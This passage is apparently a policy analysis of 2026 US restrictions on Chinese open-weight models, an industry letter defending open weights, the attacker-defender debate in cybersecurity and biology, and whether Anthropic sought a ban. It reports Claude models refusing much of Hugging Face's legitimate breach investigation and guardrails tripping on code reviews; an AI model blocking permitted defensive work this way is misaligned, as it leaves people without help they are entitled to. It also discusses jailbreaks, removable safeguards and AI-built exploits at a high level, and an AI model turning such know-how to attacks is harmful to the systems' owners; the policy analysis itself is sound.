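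For an American company using K3, sanctions on Moonshot might have had much the same effect as a rule about Chinese models, since either could have scared off the companies hosting K3.

The purchasing restrictions went ahead anyway. The DHS order against DeepSeek is dated 24 July, the Friday of that same week and the day Nvidia, Microsoft and others published their letter. The public learned of the order only in October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*).

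### Restrictions up to December 2026

Governments had first restricted Chinese models on their own devices. In early 2025 the governors of Texas, New York and Virginia restricted DeepSeek, and lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills to keep it and other Chinese models off state-issued devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's order, *EO 46*, forbids anyone to use DeepSeek's applications on state equipment or networks, and gave employees and contractors until 12 February 2025 to delete them. In December 2025 a federal law targeted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

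The order of July 2026 goes further. DHS told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products at once and to remove those they had, including other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. An agency that wants to keep one must ask within 60 days for written approval from CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. If the 60 days ran from 24 July, the deadline passed about a month before DHS published the order. The order rests on a 2018 law that created a council to review suppliers who might endanger national security. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that after the council recommends excluding a supplier, DHS can issue an order for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for its own agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

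PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* describes a contract clause that also restricts contractors, who may not supply an excluded company's products or use them in carrying out the contract. A software firm covered by the clause could not use DeepSeek to write code for a civilian agency, though it could use it for a private client. The order does not restrict private businesses or individuals, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). It names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, not Alibaba or Moonshot, whose model had started the argument.

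Of the four shelved measures, the advisory came closest to happening. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint warning, but it focused more on accusing DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of malicious distillation than on warning their customers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found no new Entity List additions over distillation by mid-October, despite the earlier threat. The White House's August framework left open models alone, and the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that officials were still negotiating the use of Chinese models separately.

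In November those negotiations produced a milder idea. Three unnamed people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule. The plan resembles the "public pressure campaigns" that Axios's source described in July, so that source now looks well informed. A disclosure rule would have the same problem as a ban, because a company can only disclose the Chinese models it knows about.

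Congress may want more than disclosure. The joint House report came out on 20 November, ending an investigation that began in April, three months before K3. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the investigation also examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. The committees want the government to support an American open-weight alternative, and they want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Smalley also lists a recommendation to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These proposals have no legal force. If Congress adopted the one on infrastructure, it would cover every Chinese developer and bind private companies, such as electricity utilities,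 that do no work for the government.

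## The open letter for open weights and the dispute over attackers and defenders

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter of 24 July, was meant to head off restrictions before officials formally proposed any. It has fewer than a thousand words and never mentions China, Moonshot or Kimi K3. It defends open weights in general, although the measures that officials had reportedly discussed all concerned Chinese labs. A company could therefore sign it without defending a Chinese supplier.

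### The case in the letter

Nvidia and the other signatories compare open weights to open-source software. In the 1980s, open-source pioneers rejected the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code, and open-source software now supports most of the internet. The signatories hope open weights will play a similar role in AI. The comparison is a bit loose, because weights are not equivalent to source code.

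The economic case for open weights is that a start-up or university can build on an advanced model without training one, and can save the expensive frontier models for the hardest problems. Open weights also create competition among cloud services, chipmakers and applications as well as among model developers. Customers can keep control of their data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid depending on a single supplier.

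The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of the weights on release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban, because attackers use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that closed models aren't safe by default. Attackers can breach closed models, the models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and if everyone depends on a few providers, one failure hurts many people.

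A good example of that last point came in June, though the letter doesn't use it. After the Commerce Department's order, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stayed offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios, and anyone using them for security work had to switch to other tools. Scientific American warned that such withdrawals could push defenders towards weaker tools or Chinese ones.

The signatories defend distillation as a normal part of model development and want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful copying. They ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei could agree to that if a dangerous test result counts as a demonstration, but not if regulators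 have to wait for actual damage.

### Who signed, and what they stand to gain

The letter went from 25 signatories on 24 July to 77 by about 27 July, with Google and OpenAI signing over the weekend between those dates. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August and wrote that Microsoft had shepherded the letter. The copy of Nvidia's letter on Microsoft's website listed more than 270 on 3 August. Amazon had signed by then, but Anthropic had not.

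Nvidia makes money whenever someone needs chips to run a model, and it has another reason to favor open weights. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that businesses running open models could become Nvidia's main customers, because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by building their own chips. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that run models. Meta and Mistral build open models, and Hugging Face distributes them. Coinbase and DoorDash, which both use Chinese models, want to keep their bills down. So does the coding company Replit, whose president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

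OpenAI's motive is harder to work out, because it sells mostly closed models and a ban on Chinese models would remove cheap competitors. Forlini suggests OpenAI feared government control over which models companies can offer. OpenAI had worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It also gave up little by signing, since the letter doesn't oblige anyone to publish weights.

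Anthropic's interest is just as plain. It sells access to closed models at premium prices, was valued at $965 billion in May, and was preparing to go public in July. Cheap open models threaten those prices. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the companies with the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google then signed a letter opposing a crackdown, so the closed business model can't fully explain why Anthropic didn't sign.

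### What Amodei accepts and what he disputes

In Anthropic's post, Amodei accepts that open weights expand access to the AI economy, strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", and give customers more control. He also accepts the letter's remedy for unlawful distillation. He rejects the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to build and that defenders necessarily gain more than attackers when many people can use a capable model. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

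The word "necessarily" is Amodei's. The signatories wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. They did not write that defenders gain more than attackers. Nvidia made stronger claims elsewhere. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", and Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* urges regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Amodei's objection applies better to those statements than to the letter.

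The two sides are closer on the facts than they sound, and both admit uncertainty. They disagree about what the government should do while that uncertainty remains, and the answer depends on how each mechanism works.

### Whether openness makes safeguards easier to develop

Researchers who have the weights can examine and attack a model as often as they like, while most outsiders see only a closed model's outputs. If more people examine a model, they should find more faults and have more ideas for fixing them. The signatories have a good argument on this point.

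The trouble comes after someone finds a fix. Users of open-source software install security updates because they want to be safe. A person who wants help with an attack has no reason to install a better safeguard and can keep the old copy of the model. A closed developer can put a new filter in front of every customer on the same day. It also sees real attempts at misuse across many accounts, which teaches it things that an outside researcher with a downloaded file can't learn. Openness therefore probably helps people invent safeguards, while making it harder to keep them in place and to learn from actual misuse. (Whether a safeguard can survive in published weights is a technical question of its own.)

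There is little direct evidence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The model's safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. However, it appeared more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) than other Chinese open-weight models. These results count slightly against the letter, but they may reflect how much effort Z.ai put into safeguards rather than anything about open weights.

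Z.ai was more cautious with its next model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls. Z.ai would have had less reason to wait if it had expected outsiders to do this work better after release.

In a fair test, independent teams would spend equal time and money trying to extract harmful help from open and closed models of similar ability. They would repeat the test a year later on new models, after outsiders had worked on the open ones. If the open models had caught up, the letter's claim would look right. Historians of the field could also trace how many of the safeguards in closed models began as outside research on open weights. If many did, openness would be helping the closed labs too, and Amodei's doubt would be hard to defend.

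### Finding and fixing software flaws

Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity can use the same model to find flaws in a program. The defender then has to confirm each flaw, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else, distribute it and get people to install it, while the attacker needs only one flaw that is still exploitable somewhere. The defender's advantages are that a single fix protects everyone who installs it and that a software maker can search its own code before selling the product.

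AI has helped defenders find software vulnerabilities. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to identify 271 vulnerabilities that it then fixed in one version of the Firefox browser, Scientific American reported. The UK Government ran weekly sessions in which teams used frontier models to search its public code for flaws. But Mozilla used a closed model with restricted access. Its success shows that defenders benefit from strong AI, which Amodei doesn't dispute, but provides little evidence about the effects of publishing weights.

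Fixing flaws is slower than finding them, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) treats it as the bottleneck. Attackers can also learn from a published fix where the flaw was. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, researchers gave 18 recent Firefox security fixes to Mythos Preview, which turned 8 of them into working attacks on unpatched copies. Developing such attacks used to require scarce experts, so organisations could often wait to install updates.

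Secrecy doesn't give defenders much time either. In October, several groups using GPT-5.6 Sol found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. They planned to release the fix before describing the problem, but it got out more than six hours early. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dan Lorenc, a security executive whose company had heard that something was coming in PHP and independently found the same flaw that night.

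Organisations that patch slowly are most at risk. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) starts from the observation that there are more vulnerabilities than attackers can exploit. Many badly protected organisations have been safe mainly because attackers hadn't got to them, and cheap AI gives attackers more capacity. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that defenders in critical sectors also have to wait until someone can show that an AI tool is reliable, while attackers don't. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that experts in early polling leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

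Hardware requirements offer some protection against attackers. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) observes that people running models locally are usually limited to small ones, which are weaker than the best closed models. But attackers can rent hardware to run larger models, and the price is falling. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models in two security firms' tests, and that it cost roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

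### Who gains when weights become public

Withholding a model delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) expresses this idea mathematically. A state agency or a rich criminal group might steal the weights, distill the model or buy access through a middleman, but a hospital's security team probably can't. If withholding the model delays the hospital for longer than it delays the criminals, it may do more harm than good.

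Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate, λ per year. The chance that a member of the group still has none after t years is e^(−λt), and publication adds that fraction of the model's full usefulness. His baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. At one year, publication adds 39% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders, if the model is equally useful to both. That comparison favours the letter, but a third group, opportunists, has almost no alternative to the published model. Their rate is close to zero, so they gain nearly 100%.

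The result then depends on how much damage opportunists do and how much protection defenders build. Commey doesn't claim to know either, and each of the four release policies he compares comes out best under some assumptions. His baseline rates are also assumptions, and they look slow. They imply average waits of about 13 months for the attackers and 17 for the defenders, but the UK's AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable on 70 narrow cyber tasks to the best closed models released four months earlier. When open substitutes arrive that quickly, one company's decision to withhold a model matters less to everyone.

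One compromise is to give defenders the model first, which *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls differential access. This works only if defenders finish protecting their systems before the weights are released and before attackers find a substitute. Under Commey's assumptions, the probability that they do is μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)), where μ is the average rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years.

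If defenders need a month on average, a head start of two weeks, the length of Z.ai's delay, gives them a 36% chance of finishing in time. Four and a half months, roughly the lag that AISI measured, gives them 92%. If they need six months on average, the chances fall to 7% and 45%. A delay of a few months could therefore help a browser maker a lot but do little for a hospital with old equipment.

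Anthropic and OpenAI already run programmes that give approved security professionals fewer restrictions. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* reports that OpenAI's programme covers thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams responsible for critical software. That is a tiny fraction of everyone who defends a computer system. Exclusion matters less for most small organisations, which never hunt for flaws and rely on their suppliers' fixes, than for independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software. *Asymmetry by Design* raises the contribution of these researchers and volunteers as an objection to differential access, along with the risk of favouring some companies over their competitors.

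### The Hugging Face investigation

The signatories' best practical example comes from Hugging Face, which signed the letter. OpenAI's models attacked the company from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 recorded events and wanted AI to reconstruct the sequence, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. This required giving a model large amounts of genuine attack material.

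The company's investigators first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

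Some reports overstate the Chinese model's role. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions the model only for analyzing the breach after detection. It attributes the detection to AI-assisted monitoring, without naming a model. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), however, wrote that Hugging Face also used the Chinese model to detect the breach.

The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need, at short notice, a capable model that won't refuse them. Security researchers had complained about Fable's guardrails in June, and one wrote that asking for a code review set them off, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*. The case is weaker evidence that defenders need open weights, because Anthropic could have set its safeguards differently for a known investigator. But an approval programme helps only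 defenders who joined before the attack, and they still have to send sensitive data to the provider. Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a suitable model ready in advance, and added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, calling open source the fastest way to give defenders the capabilities that attackers already have (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His business depends on open models, but he is right that they let his team work "without asking anyone's permission".

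Attackers can use open-weight models too. The permissiveness that made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face also worried CAISI. But the intruders were closed models, so keeping their weights private had not protected the victim. One investigation can't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

By autumn there was some evidence about the effects of releasing a strong open-weight model. Nathan Lambert, whose publication Interconnects AI signed the letter, had argued that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability and that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April.

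"Black October", a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that included the PHP flaws, came next. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He also concedes that "fine" understates the expensive work ahead for anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period. He cites a test in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on Firefox, but notes that a real attacker would still have had to get people to visit a malicious website.

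Lambert's standard is demanding. He asks whether open models have crippled infrastructure in a way nobody had seen before AI, and by late October he had no evidence that they had. Ordinary attacks can become much more common without meeting that standard. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some had interrupted services or given attackers a foothold. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, but they worked faster, more cheaply and more persistently.

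One would expect this if opportunists were gaining the most. It is also the best public evidence for Amodei's side, but it doesn't isolate the effect of open weights. In a post quoted in Whitehouse's *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026), the NCSC blames automated hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models on a provider's servers, so if open models disappeared, some attackers would presumably buy that access instead.

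To settle the cyber question, investigators would need to record which model each attacker used and how they got it. They could then compare the months before and after a major open release. A rise in successful break-ins at organisations that are slow to patch, mostly using the new model, would support Amodei. If attackers only switched from resold closed models to open ones, while defenders used the new weights to fix many more flaws, that would support the signatories. Amodei wants pre-release testing to answer this question, but testing can't settle it alone because it can measure how well a model attacks a system but not how quickly thousands of organisations will install a fix.

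### Viruses and vaccines

Biology is Amodei's main example of an advantage for attackers, and his argument is much stronger here. He worries that sufficiently capable models could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon. He writes that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

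That programme was fast by historical standards. American regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and much of the world waited far longer for doses. AI could do little about most of that delay, because Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of the genome's publication and the rest of the time went on trials, manufacturing and distribution. A software company can copy a fix to millions of machines almost for free, but people have to make and administer every dose of a vaccine.

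Almost every organisation has computers to protect, but relatively few develop vaccines or run disease surveillance, so governments and AI companies can identify most of them and give them vetted access to a closed model. Publishing the weights would therefore help defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity, even if it helped attackers equally in both.

The main reply to Amodei is that attackers also have physical work to do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but that their lack of expertise and the laboratory work itself still hold them back. Organised groups can do more with the same help because they can pool skills and equipment. States gain less in relative terms because they already have experts, though a small improvement could matter a lot to an advanced programme. A single figure for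 how much a model helps attackers would miss these differences.

The evidence on current open models is thin. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus but did no laboratory work. Some used Kimi K3 and others used an early version of Beam, which had not yet been released, and none knew which model they were using. The report concludes that neither model offers novices material help. That conclusion is too strong, because the trial was small, had a significant outlier, and could easily have missed a real effect. It also seems to conflict with the doubling or tripling of success that Amodei suggested in January. The two may be compatible, though, because studies that measure written plans aren't directly comparable with studies that measure laboratory work, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns.

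A better trial would give novices and small teams a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Some would use the open model with its safeguards removed, and others would use only ordinary reference material. Researchers would score planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately, with enough participants that one person couldn't change the result. If the model made no difference in the laboratory, Amodei's fear would be premature for that model. If it helped novices finish, the signatories would have to show that open access speeds up defence by a comparable amount, and the history of COVID-19 vaccines suggests this would be hard.

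Such trials have to happen before release. In cybersecurity, governments can watch what attackers do with a new model and adjust, though some people will be harmed in the meantime. If a regulator waited for "demonstrated harms" in biology, and took that to mean actual damage, the first harm could be an epidemic, and the weights would already be on thousands of hard drives.

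## The accusation that Anthropic wanted a ban, and its record since 2023

Amodei was also answering people who thought Anthropic was behind the talk of a ban. The best known is David Sacks, an AI investor and President Trump's former AI czar, who still co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. On 19 July, three days after Kimi K3's launch, Sacks wrote on X that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", according to Axios. He called those labs a duopoly in AI revenue, which can only mean OpenAI and Anthropic.

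The case behind the accusation is stronger than that one sentence. Cheap open models threatened Anthropic's prices just as the company was preparing to go public. Anthropic had told officials for three years that powerful open weights could be dangerous, and it wanted mandatory tests that a downloadable model might be unable to pass. A company in that position doesn't need to ask for a ban, because its customers will lose the open alternative anyway if it alarms officials about Chinese models and gets a strict enough testing law.

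Other investors agreed with Sacks. According to WIRED, Chamath Palihapitiya, who hosts the All-In podcast with him, wrote that "tricking the US Government" with "a China boogeyman" would protect the investors in OpenAI and Anthropic at everyone else's expense. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* accuses Anthropic of a "regulatory capture scheme". Regulatory capture means that established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

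Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, was milder. In an interview hours before Amodei's post, reported in Fox Business' *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*, he said it would be "complete insanity" to restrict which models American businesses can use while the rest of the world uses them freely. But he also said he was "not anti-Anthropic", and in the remarks Fox Business published, he did not accuse Anthropic of seeking a ban. Palantir had signed the open letter and was working with Nvidia on a product for the government built on open-weight models.

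Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made one of the bluntest public attacks on open weights that week. He called them "inherently decelerationist" and predicted that the administration would create a lot of regulatory risk around Chinese open-weight models, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. By writing about "the leading closed labs", Sacks holds Anthropic responsible for OpenAI's views as well as its own.

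The most specific claim came from an unnamed source close to the administration, who told Axios that leading AI labs "or their allies" approached officials every three to five months with an idea to ban open-source models. Axios paraphrased the source, and its wording doesn't name Anthropic. "Allies" could mean investors, hired lobbyists or like-minded campaign groups. The claim could be true of OpenAI or a think tank without making Amodei's denial false. None of these accusers cited a document in which Anthropic asks for a ban.

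### Three meanings of "ban"

Someone who says that Anthropic wanted a ban might mean a total ban, which would outlaw open-weight models however weak they are. They might mean a ban on American companies using Chinese models, the option officials were reportedly discussing. Or they might mean release rules that apply equally to open and closed models but some open models can't satisfy.

Amodei's denial clearly covers a total ban. In context, it also covers a ban on Chinese models, because he had just described the reports about one. It doesn't cover release rules, some of which he proposes in the same post. So the denial would be false if Anthropic had ever advocated either ban, and misleading if its release rules would have had nearly the same effect as a ban.

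### The Senate hearing of July 2023

On 25 July 2023 Amodei testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. He mainly asked that new models pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before public release, with outside organisations and government security experts running some of the tests. The transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

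Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked whether the law should require developers to be able to terminate a model. Amodei said that made a lot of sense. He said that ideally tests would catch the danger first, and "basically prior restraint" would keep a dangerous model from being released. But he expected the tests to miss something at least once, so he also wanted a way to recall or modify models after release.

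Bengio raised open models early in the hearing, and Amodei gave his own view of them near the end. Bengio had just said that publishing dangerous systems opens the door to "all the bad actors", and had asked the government to define such systems and make sure that developers evaluate them carefully before release. Amodei said he strongly shared this view, then qualified it. He saw room for small and medium-sized open models, whose benefits might outweigh their risks. He thought even the largest ones released so far posed relatively limited risks, and he wasn't sure he objected to them. But he was worried about scaling, which he thought was taking open models down "a very dangerous path". After an uncontrolled release, he said, a model is "entirely out of your hands". He thought it might be possible to build guardrails that are harder to remove, and told the senators to challenge the advocates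 of open models to do it.

This testimony is good evidence that Amodei didn't want a total ban, since he defended some open models to senators who were inclined to be strict. It contains almost nothing about Chinese models. When Senator Josh Hawley asked about prohibiting components made in China, Amodei said he didn't know much about the subject and turned to the risk of American technology reaching the wrong people.

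Amodei did support release rules. If the law requires a developer to be able to recall a model, and nobody can recall published weights, then no open model covered by that law can comply. Amodei didn't spell out this consequence, and he gave the two answers that led to it separately. Blumenthal's question was about models that spread like a virus, and nobody had mentioned open source in that part of the discussion. But a senator who took all of Amodei's advice literally would have written a law that kept large open models off the market.

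When Amodei "strongly" agreed with Bengio, he was responding to remarks about evaluation, and he began by saying that he wanted to be precise because there was nuance to his view. His agreement doesn't commit him to Bengio's earlier and stronger suggestion in the hearing that governments stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models, which is close to a ban at the frontier.

### SB 1047 and the statements of 2024

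In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, asked the public whether the government should restrict powerful models with widely available weights. On 25 March, two days before comments closed, Anthropic published *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* on its website. Anthropic wrote that most, and perhaps all, existing AI systems were safe to publish openly, but that a culture of fully open release of future frontier systems might be hard to reconcile with public safety. If more capable models turned out to be dangerous, it wrote, a developer who wanted to publish the weights would have to train the model to resist misuse and make sure this training survived fine-tuning by others.

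Critics could most fairly quote this statement, out of Anthropic's early ones, against Amodei. Nobody had a reliable way to make safeguards survive fine-tuning, so the condition would have indefinitely blocked the release of a dangerous open model. But Anthropic said explicitly that it was discussing a possibility. The government's report that July advised against restricting the open models of the day and recommended watching for risks in later ones, which was compatible with what Anthropic had written. The accusers of 2026 did not point to a submission to the inquiry in which Anthropic asked for restrictions, which would be much better evidence.

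A company's response to a specific bill is better evidence of its position than a statement of principle. California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. No open-weight model had used that much compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest prominent one that summer, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the threshold was about 2.6 times that.

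For models above the threshold, the bill required developers to write and follow a safety plan, and forbade them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The term meant harm on the scale of mass casualties from a weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers also had to be able to shut their models down. Open-source developers objected that they couldn't shut down a model once its weights were public, and Wiener limited the duty to copies under the developer's control.

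This removed the most obvious conflict with open weights, but a subtler one remained. The original developer was still responsible for versions that other people fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Removing a model's refusals costs a tiny fraction of that. A company planning to publish a very large model would therefore have had to consider what the model could do without its safeguards. SB 1047 didn't ban open weights, but it might have forbidden the release of some future models if those capabilities were dangerous enough.

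In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic told the California legislature that it would support SB 1047 only if the bill was amended. Its biggest request was that the state mostly not police companies' precautions before any harm occurred, and instead hold a company liable if poor precautions led to a catastrophe. It also asked legislators to drop a planned new regulator. Legislators accepted many of its requests, and on 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

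The letters do not fit the accusation well. A company that wanted to use SB 1047 against open models would have had reason to keep the strict early version, which included a regulator and allowed enforcement before any harm occurred. Anthropic asked for changes that made the bill easier for every large developer, including those who publish weights. It also had a selfish reason to ask, since the bill would have covered its own models. OpenAI, which would have gained as much as Anthropic from a barrier against open models, opposed the bill outright. But Amodei eventually, and cautiously, favoured a law that might have stopped some open releases, and Sacks would be right to count that as support for release rules.

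### From DeepSeek to SB 53

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that shocked American investors much as Kimi K3 did eighteen months later. Amodei responded with an essay arguing for tighter chip controls rather than a ban on Chinese models. In March, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, Anthropic recommended that the government build up its ability to test both American and foreign models for national security risks. It didn't ask the government to stop American companies from using DeepSeek.

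In July 2025, Amodei called open source a "red herring" on the Big Technology podcast. He said that when a competitor releases a model, he cares whether it is good, not whether it is open. He argued that outsiders can't read a model's weights the way they can read source code, and that somebody still has to pay to run a large model in the cloud. This doesn't contradict his 2023 statement, which was about misuse rather than competition. If he meant it, Anthropic had little commercial reason to want a ban in 2025. The remark is weaker evidence about 2026, because by then companies such as Coinbase were cutting their AI bills by using Chinese models.

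Anthropic's regulatory proposals that year were mild. In July 2025 it suggested a national transparency standard for companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research and capital spending, according to PPC Land. In September it endorsed California's SB 53, Wiener's replacement for SB 1047, which Newsom signed the same month. SB 53 requires developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have over $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety framework and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. The law lets the state fine companies that break the rules but does not let it stop a release.

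A developer of open-weight models can meet every requirement of SB 53. It doesn't have to recall weights or prove that its safeguards will survive fine-tuning. The law therefore doesn't prevent open-weight releases, and Anthropic's endorsement of it doesn't support the accusation that the company wanted a ban.

Even so, in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. A week later Amodei answered what he called "inaccurate claims" about the company's positions and stressed how much it agreed with the Trump administration, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) reported. Sacks thus first made the charge of regulatory capture about state laws, nine months before Kimi K3, and extended it to open weights when the politics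 changed.

### What Anthropic asked for in 2026, in public and in private

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was asking for much tougher rules. In June it proposed letting the government block unsafe frontier models, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). It also backed a Massachusetts bill. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that the version Anthropic supported required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, public reports on the results, and penalties that the state attorney general could seek in court. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without those provisions.

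These are release rules, or close to them, and Anthropic advocated them openly. Whether an open model could pass depends on how the testers treat safeguards that anyone can remove. On this point, the documents support critics who say Anthropic advocated rules that could keep some open models off the market, but they don't show that it advocated a ban.

The evidence that Anthropic wanted a ban on Chinese models consists of reporting about private conversations, and the wording varies between reports. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* describes the two companies as "raising alarms" about Chinese open models. The *New York Times* covered the same lobbying in late July, but two outlets summarise its report differently. According to Phoenix Technology (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news site, the *Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied regulators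 to express concern about Chinese open models, citing five people familiar with the matter. Phoenix's summary attributes the quiet push for restrictions to OpenAI's allies. According to The Decoder, the *Times* reported that both companies were privately lobbying to restrict the models.

A later *Times* report went further and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds, if The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises it correctly. Anthropic declined to comment.

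Someone can tell an official that a model is dangerous without asking for a ban on it. "Restrictions on Chinese rivals" needn't mean a ban on using their models either, since Anthropic openly wants to restrict Chinese labs' access to chips and punish them for distillation. The later report is therefore compatible with Amodei's denial. But it doesn't rule out that someone from Anthropic told an official in a meeting that American companies should stop using Kimi. Such private advocacy would make "never advocated" false.

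Public documents can't settle whether Anthropic wanted a ban. American companies have to file quarterly lobbying reports that give the amount spent, the topics and bills discussed, and which parts of the government their lobbyists contacted, but they don't have to disclose what they asked for. A report that listed "open-weight models" would look the same whether the lobbyist had argued for a ban or against one.

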